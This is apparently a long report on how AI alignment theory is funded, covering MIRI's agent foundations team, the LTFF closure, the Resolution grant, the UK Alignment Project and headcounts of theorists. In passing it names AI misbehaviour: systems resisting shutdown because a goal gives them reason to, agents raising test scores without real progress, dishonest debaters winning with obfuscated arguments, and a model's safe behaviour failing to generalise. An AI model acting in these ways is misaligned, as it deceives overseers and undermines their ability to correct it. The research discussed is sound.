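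Other theorists did better in the same round. Besides the $593,000 for Eisenstat's programme, SFF recommended $258,000 for John Wentworth, $202,000 for James Payor and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. With AFFINE's two grants, the total was about $1.4 million, or 4 per cent of the round. Theorists outside MIRI still had a significant supporter, but all of this money came from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, through a process whose results can change from year to year.

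In 2026 AFFINE brought thirty people to the Czech Republic for a month-long seminar on the foundations of alignment. Demski was among the mentors. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced, but the participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to AFFINE's retrospective, the organisers solved this by giving them an explicit goal, which was to work only on ambitious theory that they could not make much progress on in a month.

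The organisers then asked for money to prepare a second seminar, scheduled for January 2027. Their Manifund proposal, *AFFINE Event-Prep*, was to pay three of them the minimum wage for two months, and it received $10,000. They also hope to start a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub, which would need a much larger funder.

### Small grants to individuals

For years, a theorist without an employer could apply to LTFF. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking organisation that ran it. By 2024 LTFF was giving roughly $5 million to $6 million a year, much more than in its early years. Its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025, though the true figure may be higher because some grants are private. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it.

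*Closing the LTFF* (2026), by the fund's head, Caleb Parikh, explains that several other funders now make large numbers of AI safety grants, whereas few did in 2017. LTFF had also relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations and made grants on the side, and they now thought they could do more good in their other work. The fund's managers did not attribute the closure to the research they had funded.

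Parikh also had legal reasons. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or projects close to policy advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds, and he found himself limiting what he would consider. This affects independent theorists, who apply as individuals, even if a fund's managers admire their work.

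EA Funds has replaced LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and started with about $1 million. It will mainly support technical safety and governance, usually with grants below $150,000, and will accept applications from individuals at any time. Its founders want to tolerate failure and to find projects that "nobody thought to ask for", which should suit an unusual theorist. But they also argue that the field most lacks new organisations, a need that a researcher who wants to spend three years on a definition would not meet. Even if the fund spent all its starting money on theory, it could pay only about seven people at Demski's rate for a year.

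The new fund also has to earn donors' trust. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, will not apply its earlier evaluation of LTFF to a fund with a new team and a different scope. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

LTFF's closure may not reduce the total money available to individuals. The fund's managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that uses SFF's scoring method and can pay individuals. The first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from several donors, at least two and a half times what LTFF gave in a good year. But theorists will compete with companies and advocacy groups for this money, and none of it is set aside for theorists.

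### Good Ventures' narrower giving

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and to stop entering new ones by default. When Open Philanthropy announced the change, readers tried to work out which areas these were, and named wild animal and invertebrate welfare and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. They did not name any alignment theory group, so there is little reason to think that the decision directly ended a theory programme.

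Open Philanthropy expected to set a higher bar for grants that took up much of Good Ventures' attention. This could also have affected theorists, because an unfamiliar research programme takes more explaining than a test of a language model. Moskovitz wrote in the discussion that he had once treated money and everything else as practically unlimited, but now had to ration his energy and attention. He wanted other donors to share the work of choosing and defending unusual grants.

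Oliver Habryka, who later started Lightcone Commons, objected that unusual work, including MIRI's and research on decision theory, had helped draw donors such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin into the field. He feared that less support for such work would put off similar donors in the future. Losing them would hurt agent foundations in particular, because Buterin and another cryptocurrency donor had provided so much of MIRI's money in 2021.

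Later events suggest that any effect on theory was small. Open Philanthropy hired Jake Mendel late in 2024, and its theory grants increased as a result. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and a few other subjects.

### Why the support might not come back

Slow theory can lose its funding without anyone being hostile to it. AFFINE's organisers blame ordinary incentives. They write that "Status- and funding incentives select for legibility", and that most training programmes require results within months. They argue that in a field without settled concepts, a researcher can meet such a deadline only by adopting somebody's framework too early and solving problems within it. AFFINE wants to give attention to the confusions that "every output-driven incentive in the ecosystem quietly punishes".

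Demski's record illustrates the difficulty for a funder. By the time he wrote his request, he had 19 papers, 294 citations and hundreds of essays. He could show that other researchers read his work, but not that tiling was much closer to helping anyone build a safe system. A research programme that was making no progress would also lack that evidence, and AFFINE's argument gives a funder no way to tell it from one that is progressing slowly.

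Companies are unlikely to make up the difference. If Demski worked out when an AI system can trust its successor, he would publish the answer and every developer could use it, including those that hadn't funded the work. Companies also publish experiments that help their rivals, but they can often use the results themselves within months. Demski thinks tiling theory has "a long way to go" before it yields advice that is not already obvious, so a company that funded it would wait longer for a benefit it would share with the whole industry.

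Very few people can do this work or judge it, either. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference in March 2026 with about 35 places. Many more people may be interested, but a field that meets on this scale has few experts to spare as grantmakers. Those who understand a proposal best may well be the applicant's colleagues or competitors. When Demski wrote his request, he knew of nobody still working on tiling except himself and his students.

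AFFINE's organisers expect AI to make such people more important. They report that models are already very good at well-specified mathematics, but doubt that models will be as good at finding the right questions in a field with no agreed framework. People would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. If the organisers are right, a funder that lets this group of experts disappear could not simply buy the same ability from an AI company later.

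A group that has split up is hard to put back together. Demski wrote in his request that many results on tiling had never been published, and he hoped to spend part of 2025 preparing some of them. MIRI had done some of its research in secret, and he thought this had slowed the work by cutting off feedback. A successor to a theorist who leaves with ten years of unpublished ideas may have to rediscover them all, whereas an interpretability team that closes usually leaves papers and code that a newcomer can run.

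Suppose that each researcher has an 80 per cent chance of finding money for another year. The chance of lasting five years is $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent. If three people are working on the problem and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them lasts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.8^5)^3 \approx 0.70.$$

A line of work that shrinks from three researchers to one becomes much more likely to die out. The three would often depend on the same few donors, though, so a group is less safe than its size suggests. A five-year grant would remove most of the risk for a single researcher.

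Training new people can reverse some of the damage. Demski's two student co-authors needed only a few months to contribute to a paper, and AFFINE found thirty people for its seminar. But neither example yet shows that newcomers will find funding to stay in the subject for years.

### MIRI had the money and still stopped

The obvious objection is that MIRI could have kept the team. It ended 2024 with enough money for two years, partly because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had founded the programme, could read its unpublished results and had good reason to want it to succeed. If they decided it was no longer worth funding, an outside donor with less information should hesitate before taking it on.

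MIRI's later finances strengthen the objection. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI reported raising $3.4 million from its fundraiser, including $1.6 million in matching money from SFF, followed by $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz. These gifts roughly tripled its reserves. Before most of that money arrived, MIRI (2025) had expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. Five researchers at Demski's rate would cost $720,000, or 9 per cent of that budget. MIRI still supports what it calls "a small amount" of in-house alignment research, but plans to spend the new money mainly on communications and governance.

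MIRI also decided against hosting the team with outside funding. That arrangement would have cost MIRI much less than paying salaries, so a lack of funds cannot explain the decision.

Defenders of theory can reply that MIRI was judging only one programme. In the comments on the newsletter, a MIRI staff member wrote that its leaders did not have enough hope in "Agent Foundations in particular" to keep funding it. The same person was glad the work existed and expected MIRI to sponsor other kinds of alignment research. Wentworth studies whether very different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts, which is a separate question from whether an agent can trust its successor (the tiling problem). The recent proofs about debate use different methods from both. A decision to abandon tiling is therefore weak evidence about Wentworth's research or debate.

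MIRI has also kept some ties to theory. It was due to receive, on behalf of Eisenstat's programme, half of the programme's 2025 grant from SFF. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six Main Track evaluators in that round, and the Main Track recommended $251,000 of the money. The published figures do not show how either scored the programme, so this is only weak evidence about their views.

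MIRI also concluded that the whole field of alignment research had moved too slowly, but that judgement applies to experiments as much as to theory. A donor who fully accepts it should probably fund policy work, and one who rejects it as too gloomy cannot use it as a reason to prefer experiments.

This reply is more convincing for theory in general than for Demski's own research, which is close to the work MIRI knew best and chose to stop funding. MIRI said it stopped because results would come too late, and Demski accepts that they might. He told potential donors that abstract research like his often takes decades to find an application, while many people expect superintelligence within a few years.

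## The case that theory is well funded if it moves fast

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving agreed to fund Resolution, a new non-profit trying to do alignment theory in years rather than decades. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, helped to propose debate as an alignment method in 2018 and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. People who think theory is well funded can point to this grant, a new institute for mathematicians and a British government fund, all of which have appeared since July 2025.

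### What Resolution received

The grant is worth up to $160 million. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. It is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. Resolution will pass on a small part of the $108 million to outside researchers and to services the whole field uses.

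Irving brought colleagues from UK AISI's alignment team and teamed up with Timaeus, a non-profit whose head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics. They launched as Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving announced a new name in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, after they discovered that a start-up run by a friend was already called Sequent.

In its launch post, Resolution planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The firm part of the grant alone met that fundraising target. It would pay for 750 years of one person's research at the $144,000 a year that Abram Demski requested for his work on tiling. Resolution will get far fewer years because it pays well above academic and non-profit rates and intends to buy a lot of computing. The sum is still very large by the field's past standards. Transformer's *UK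 launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million, a ninth of what Resolution is sure to receive.

Theory will get less than the grant's full $160 million, because some of the money will pay for experiments. Neither of Resolution's announcements gives the split between the two.

### What it hopes to prove

AI companies mostly rely on good behaviour in training and tests carrying over to other situations. Irving distrusts this, partly because of something he saw at DeepMind in about 2022 and described to 80,000 Hours in August 2026. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they then trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving expects circumstances to change much more when models surpass human ability, and nobody has data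 on how models behave beyond that point. His interviewer objected that more capable models might generalise better. Irving accepted that they might, but thought the companies were relying on this too heavily.

Resolution wants reasons for confidence that are available before anyone trains a superhuman system. Some would come from a better science of how neural networks learn. Timaeus works on this using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with models in which many different internal settings produce the same behaviour. Other reasons would come from what theorists call asymptotic guarantees. Let $p_n$ be the chance that a system behaves unsafely after an amount of training $n$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a risk that people are willing to accept. The guarantee is that

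$$p_n \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n.$$

Theorists have proved results like this for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, but not for neural networks. Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks either. Instead, it plans to make assumptions about the training process, prove a guarantee that depends on them, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. A correct proof could still fail to protect anyone, because a real network might break the assumptions or the guarantee might require more training than anyone can afford.

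The plan depends on putting several kinds of theorist in one organisation. A game theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy for both sides in a debate, but the proof is no use if training never leads the models to that strategy. Learning theorists study which strategies training can reach. Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely two to three years away, so if the two groups worked separately and compared notes every six months, they would do so only four to six times before then.

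Irving hopes to use a simplified setting to show companies a specific obstacle, a training method that fails because of it, and another that overcomes it. Companies could then try the second method on their own systems, though he does not promise them a finished recipe.

### Semiautomated theory

In semiautomated theory, AI systems do part of the reasoning, while people choose the problems and decide which results matter. Resolution expects the work to resemble programming with AI agents at first. Staff will write instructions for the agents, use them to run experiments, and have one company's model check the work of another company's model.

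Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments because proofs can be checked. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. This gives AI companies a reliable signal of success when they train models on mathematics, and models have improved fastest on tasks with such a signal. But agents running experiments can raise a test score without learning anything true. Resolution will benefit less from this advantage because it plans to do much of its mathematics informally, and a person or another model has to judge informal arguments.

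The evidence that AI can do original mathematics is strong. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, among $n$ points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than $n$. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to solve the problem himself, called the result "a really impressive piece of work" (Hemmadi 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Resolution cites the result and the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 as signs that the time for automated alignment research has come.

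Resolution plans to test ideas with both proofs and experiments so that its own agents don't mislead it. Suppose that AI systems propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. A check that passes every good idea and 5 per cent of the bad ones leaves about 60 ideas, 10 of them good. A second check with the same error rate leaves two or three bad ideas with the 10 good ones, provided the two checks make different mistakes. A laboratory that runs only experiments has to run more of them to be as reliable, and those may all miss the same flaws.

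### An institute for mathematicians

Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September he became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop the most advanced models. According to Hemmadi, the institute aims to find precise and reusable ways to quantify the risks from AI. Coefficient Giving approved its first $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, which shows how quickly a well-known founder can now raise money.

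The institute could help with a weakness of automated mathematics, which is deciding which definitions are worth having. Good mathematicians are used to making that judgment, and some of the 30 may bring the skill to alignment. One semester is enough to learn the subject and perhaps to pick a problem. The larger effect will depend on how many of them keep working on alignment after they return to their universities, where they have students and salaries that do not depend on an AI safety funder.

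### The Alignment Project

Before Irving left government, his team at UK AISI ran the Alignment Project, the largest open competition so far with a strong interest in theory. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By its first awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one application in 13, with an average of £450,000 each.

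UK AISI organised its call by academic discipline, and *Our priority research areas* lists the disciplines roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The headings in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* include information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, and economic and game theory. The institute deliberately chose areas that it believed AI safety researchers underrated. Its call gave complexity theorists a list of suitable problems, which Open Philanthropy's call of the same year did not. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the fund, told UK AISI that proofs are useful because an AI safeguard has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a system that searches hard for any way around it, and a proof that covers every case rules out any such workaround.

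The funded work reaches well beyond computer science. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects at Stanford, and TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces one shared by economists in Toulouse and at Northwestern University. The following overview covers these projects, the three that UK AISI singled out, and the paper by Chen and colleagues on replacing debate.

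| Field | Subject of the work | Researchers | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Rules, incentives and memory design for controlling AI systems | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Theory |
| Economics | Interactions between people and AI systems that may be misaligned | Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak | Probably theory |
| Mathematical modelling | How training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Ben Van Roy | Theory |
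| Computational complexity | Checking a single AI system without a rival debater | Chen and colleagues | Theory |
| Statistics | What data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Could be either |
| Physics | A training method whose outcome is easier to predict | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Both |
| AI system design | A "Scientist AI" in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | LawZero | Building and testing |

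Four of the seven are theoretical or probably theoretical. Announcements by funders and universities are a poor sample, so the share among all 60 could be quite different, but mathematicians and economists clearly won a substantial part of the money. Canadian funders also used the same scheme to pay for four projects in fields such as game theory, statistics and physics, at up to $165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Two of the four recipients, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, belong to Amii, a research institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026).

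UK AISI's selection process favoured problems with a clear use. Assessors scored feasibility and "actionability" as well as originality, and shortlisted applicants had to explain more clearly how their work would make a difference. Van Roy's proposal to model how training goes wrong fits these criteria well, whereas a proposal to find out what an agent is would have had more trouble meeting them, even if it came from a strong mathematician.

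UK AISI first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. According to *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme that year is now unlikely, but other academic grants should follow.

### Smaller programmes

ARIA, the British research agency that also contributes to the Alignment Project, launched its own programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Under the plan, researchers would write a mathematical description of the setting in which an AI system would act, such as an electricity grid, and state exactly what counts as safe there. The system would then have to prove that its actions would very probably stay within those limits, and a simpler program could check the proof. If the description leaves out a way for the grid to fail, even a flawless proof won't prevent that failure.

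Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, trains people for this kind of research. It scheduled six taught courses for 2026, each lasting three or four weeks, and Udell and colleagues listed agent foundations, learning theory and debate among the topics. Its autumn fellowship offers three months of supervised research in London and $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Udell and colleagues select applicants on their estimated mathematical strength, and the fellowship does not require a doctorate. Iliad also has an open call for research projects, which has no deadline and accepts individuals outside universities. It does not publish the size of its grants, according to Manifund, so a theorist can't tell beforehand whether a grant would cover a month of work or a year.

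The Corrigibility Research Fund directly supports research on one of the old questions. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. This is hard to achieve because a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid that. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The average grant was $16,500, which would pay Demski for about six weeks.

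The same fund has also awarded $75,000 in prizes for completed work. Prizes suit slow theory in that researchers don't have to promise a result by a certain date, but they reach only people who had another way to support themselves while they did the work.

### Which old questions are included

Much of the theory from before 2022 fits these programmes, but some of the best-known questions from agent foundations do not.

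| Older question | In Resolution's launch plan | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| How can people supervise AI systems that know more than they do? | Central | Alignment Project |
| How can researchers estimate what a network will do without testing every case? | Listed, as "heuristic arguments" | The Alignment Research Center's stream at MATS |
| What are goals, beliefs and decisions in any capable agent? | Listed, under game theory | Iliad's courses |
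| How can a system be made to accept correction? | Not named | Corrigibility Research Fund |
| When can a system trust its own successor? | Not named | Demski's fundraising |
| Would very different minds form the same basic concepts? | Not named | SFF's 2025 grant to John Wentworth |

Resolution gives agent foundations more attention than Open Philanthropy did in 2025. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it was one of the initial areas, along with philosophy. But Resolution will begin with only some of the areas in its plan, depending on which research directors it can hire, and each director will have considerable freedom over topics and staff. If Resolution hires someone from the tradition of *Embedded Agency*, that work could have more money than it has ever had. Otherwise, agent foundations may get very little despite being on the list.

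Resolution describes agent foundations as an agenda with long-horizon goals, but it also expects some of the agenda's deep ideas to be useful sooner, as additions to existing methods for training language models. A theorist could welcome this, since ideas that nobody applies are hard to test, but it would change the work. For example, Resolution studies how a model can help supervise the training of a stronger version of itself, which is related to Demski's problem. A researcher there might find a training method that works for the next few generations of language models and reasonably stop, leaving Demski's more general question open.

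The group of people who can benefit is also narrower. Resolution wants experienced researchers and does not plan to take on those who need much mentoring, which it admits may leave them with fewer opportunities. It may also draw senior people away from other new organisations, which already struggle to find founders. Iliad helps with training, but its fellows need somewhere to go after three months. Some of the apparent growth in theory is also just existing theorists changing employers, including Resolution's founding team.

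### When nobody knows what to prove

Erdős's conjecture had been precisely stated for 80 years when the model settled it, but researchers in agent foundations are mostly still looking for the right way to state their problems. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and accepts that current models are worse at this than the best human researchers.

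A proof checker can reward a bad definition. An AI system told to find a definition of trust that leads to a provable theorem might well return the easy case of tiling, in which a system can predict its successor exactly. The proof would be correct even though the definition left out the hard part of the problem. The plan to check ideas with both proofs and experiments does not fully solve this, because an experiment built on the same definition would have the same flaw.

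AI can still help indirectly. A theorist with a new definition usually spends a long time working out what follows from it before finding that something absurd does. If a model can derive the absurd consequence in an afternoon, she can discard the definition and try another. How much she gains depends on how her time divides between the two tasks. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

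$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/10}.$$

If deriving consequences makes up 80 per cent of the work, a ten-year project speeds up by a factor of about 3.6 and takes a little under three years. If it makes up only 30 per cent, the factor is about 1.4 and the project still takes more than seven years. Proofs about debate probably resemble the first case, and much of agent foundations probably resembles the second.

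Experiments can also supply the missing questions. When Irving worked at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who had pairs of people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Dishonest debaters found they could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate, because the judge then heard a plausible case and no specific reply. Theorists now call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that it is easy to write down as a mathematical model. Nobody has a good solution yet, but anyone who works on the problem, human or machine, knows what a solution would have to do. Agent foundations has had few experiments of this kind to draw on.

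Models may soon gain the judgement they now lack. Irving expects AI companies to steadily extend training from tasks with checkable answers to tasks that need intuition, and he thinks ability at the second kind will lag, but not by years. If he is right, AI systems could soon propose definitions as good as a theorist's. People would then have to decide whether to accept a system's own account of what makes systems like it trustworthy. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the models are honest, because mistakes of judgement are much harder to catch than mistakes in a proof.

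For now, a theorist who works on definitions has more to gain from Resolution's automated research software than from its job openings. Resolution hopes to share the software with related organisations, but the security that companies require for access to their newest models may limit how much it can share.

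## Whether theory lost money or other work grew faster

MIRI stopped funding its agent foundations team in 2024, and Resolution won a very large grant in 2026, but two cases don't show whether theory as a whole has more or less money than it had in 2022. Answering that would require adding up the grants and sorting them by the kind of work they fund. A few people have tried, but it is difficult, since published totals for the largest funder's technical grants in 2024 alone range from $12 million to $168 million.

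### Sorting grants by title

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, covers the grants that Open Philanthropy publicly listed under risks from advanced AI, excluding those for policy. It sorts them by subject, usually from each grant's title alone. Technical safety had received $28 million so far that year. Evaluations and benchmarks made up 68 per cent of this, mostly because of the funder's call for benchmarks. Funding for other technical safety work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of about 83 per cent in two years.

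The projection is close to the result of scaling the roughly $9 million listed by October from ten months to twelve. That would be too low if Open Philanthropy published its grants late, and a member of its staff replied that some approved grants were not on the website. The staff member called the $28 million a modest underestimate and said it was not directly comparable with the figures for earlier years.

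The analysis has a separate category for theory, but its written findings give no total for it. They imply that theory had received at most $9 million of the listed money by October 2024, a sum it shared with interpretability, robustness, field-building and several other subjects. That would be a loss if theory received $15 million in 2022, but could be a gain if it received $3 million.

The 83 per cent drop is weak evidence of a turn against theory in particular. Much of the funding that ended after 2022 had probably never gone to theory, since the 2022 figure probably includes that year's $14.5 million for projects on deep learning systems. The shortage of technical grantmakers that Favaloro described would also have limited grants in every subject.

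Some grants have titles that don't show what kind of work they fund. Open Philanthropy's grant page *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for "Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory", which is recognisably theory. It also lists $1.6 million to an organisation called SeedAI, titled "General Support". A grant with that title could pay for proofs, experiments or lobbying, and a reader who doesn't know the recipient can't tell which. General support also suits slow theory best, so sorting grants by title is most likely to miss the theorists funded on the best terms.

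### Why 2024 has so many totals

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving put its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures make it unlikely that funding for technical work was shrinking. But the October 2024 count gave only $28 million for the same funder in 2024, compared with the $168 million reported here.

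Other totals for 2024 lie in between. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an independent July 2026 dataset of events, grants and papers, gives Open Philanthropy's own estimate for technical safety as about $50 million.

| Total for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $12 million | Technical alignment and oversight, as Transformer counted them |
| $28 million | Technical grants on the public list by October |
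| $40 million | Technical safety research, in Open Philanthropy's 2025 account |
| About $50 million | Technical safety, in Open Philanthropy's annual review |
| $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |

Most of the gap between $28 million and $168 million arises because the larger figure covers more kinds of work. If technical research received $40 million to $50 million, security and field-building account for the remaining $118 million to $128 million, at least five-sixths of the gap. Open Philanthropy paid for much of its training of safety researchers through a separate programme on global catastrophic risks, so anyone who filtered the list for AI risk would have left those grants out.

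Late and unpublished grants can explain most of the other $12 million to $22 million. In March 2025 Berger warned that the list gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the funder's work because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 per cent of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. If the same share applied to the $168 million, even a fully updated list would omit about $25 million of it.

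The funder also keeps revising its records of past years, so a year's total can depend on when someone checks it. Manifund found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's two main AI safety funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in September 2026, apparently because staff had changed the date or category of some grants.

Multi-year grants probably explain little of the gap within 2024, since both counts seem to include each grant's full amount in the year it was awarded. They affect comparisons between years much more. A list by award date shows the Center for Human-Compatible AI's five-year grant as a peak in 2021 and then nothing, although the centre had money throughout. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI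 progress. These grants add at least $138 million to the year's commitments but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. Some of the jump to $1 billion therefore reflects larger and longer grants, and researchers' yearly spending will rise by less.

The public list is now a worse guide to theory than it was in 2024. On 1 November 2026, it showed $240.6 million of grants for the year in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund. It omitted grants to Resolution, Redwood and Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, which together are worth up to $240 million. Anyone who repeated the October 2024 exercise that day would have missed Resolution and the institute, and might have concluded that the funder had hardly any interest in theory.

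### How a share can fall while the amount rises

Suppose that theory received $5 million of Coefficient Giving's $168 million in 2024 and will receive $10 million of $1 billion in 2026. Its share goes from

$$\frac{5}{168} \approx 3\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{10}{1000} = 1\%.$$

In this example, theorists have twice as much money as before, but their share of total funding has fallen by two-thirds. The total grew nearly sixfold, so theory would have needed almost $30 million to keep its 3 per cent. It could therefore be true both that funders have moved away from theory and that theory has never had so much money.

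The amount of funding for theory matters more to a theorist who needs a salary, but theory's share of the total matters more for the direction of the field, because newcomers tend to join whichever subject has the most jobs and supervisors. A stable amount can also pay for less work when salaries rise, as they have at organisations that compete with AI companies for staff.

The $5 million and $10 million figures are invented, although Tsimerman's institute alone would reach $10 million if its whole first grant counted as theory. Adding Resolution completely changes the result.

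| Part of Resolution's grant counted as theory | All theory in 2026 | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 1% |
| Half of the guaranteed $108 million | $64 million | 6.4% |
| All of the guaranteed $108 million | $118 million | 11.8% |
| The full $160 million | $170 million | 17% |

Resolution will do both proofs and experiments, so the true figure for theory as a whole probably lies between the extremes. In this example, counting even a quarter of the guaranteed money as theory would lift theory's share above its 2024 level. Spreading the grant over several years would shrink Resolution's contribution to 2026, but a fair count would also require spreading Redwood's and Epoch's grants, which would shrink the total too.

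For agent foundations, the row without Resolution is still the best guide, because Resolution may not hire anyone to lead that work. One grant may have reversed the trend for theory in general without helping slow theory.

### Counting researchers

A headcount avoids some of these problems, because a researcher on a five-year grant counts as one person each year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 620 people worked at technical AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 300 in an estimate from 2022. The author found organisations partly with an AI research tool and estimated each one's staff numbers from its website.

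Four of the active organisations, with 12 people in total, appear under agent foundations or theoretical research: Dovetail Research with five, the Alignment Research Center with four, Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. The spreadsheet also lists MIRI, with ten people, as having stopped in 2024. It gives only one headcount per organisation, so applying those numbers to the organisations that existed in 2022 gives a rough comparison.

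| | Theorists | All technical staff | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations active in 2022 | 21 | About 400 | About 5% |
| 2025, if MIRI's team had stayed | 22 | 630 | 3.5% |
| 2025, as counted | 12 | 620 | 1.9% |

By this count, theory lost people and other work grew faster. About half of the fall in theory's share would have happened even if MIRI had kept its team, because so many experimental groups opened. The rest came from the team's departure. Theory's share in 2022 was probably higher than 5 per cent, since the spreadsheet overstates how many safety researchers Anthropic and several other large employers had then.

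The loss of ten theorists is uncertain, because people who left MIRI did not necessarily leave the subject. Abram Demski, for example, kept working on tiling agents but has no row of his own in the spreadsheet. The categories also miss some theorists at other organisations. All 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute count as evaluators, although Geoffrey Irving's alignment team worked there, and the eight at Timaeus count as interpretability researchers, although much of their work is mathematical. The total also contains errors, such as two separate entries for Apart Research, with 10 and 40 people.

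One reader objected that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations and leaves out many academics who do the same work. This omission matters more for theory now than it did in 2025, because a similar count in 2026 could miss most of the academic theorists the Alignment Project supports.

Arb Research sorted the field by research agenda instead of employer in its 2025 review of technical AI safety. The accompanying data include staffing estimates for eight theoretical agendas, such as three people on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and one to ten on tiling agents. The eight estimates total 14 to 73 people, but this counts some researchers more than once and omits agent foundations, which has no estimate. Arb estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding, a single technique for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, and that more than 500, mostly at AI companies,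 work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training.

Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They tried to include early work that is hard to judge, but admitted that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Such a review is most likely to miss slow theoretical research. Even so, every headcount shows that theorists were a small minority in 2025, and only an enormous undercount would change that conclusion.

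### Counts of money by subject

In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, "foundations and strategy", a category that includes agent foundations, fell from 67 per cent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, but nearly all of that fall came from growth in other categories. The category went from six of nine events to about five of 82, and the early period was more than three times as long. These counts don't show that theory held steady, though, because the category also includes forecasting and the compiler recorded recent years in much more detail.

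The dataset's funding figures are too incomplete to rank research subjects by the money they received. It has 79 itemised entries, many of them totals for a whole fund or government programme. It assigns only about $1 million to interpretability over the entire period, although Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, $2.6 million for interpretability research in November 2023. Agent foundations appears to have received more money than its number of papers would lead one to expect. Funders may have been generous, or its researchers may have published little or used other words for their subject.

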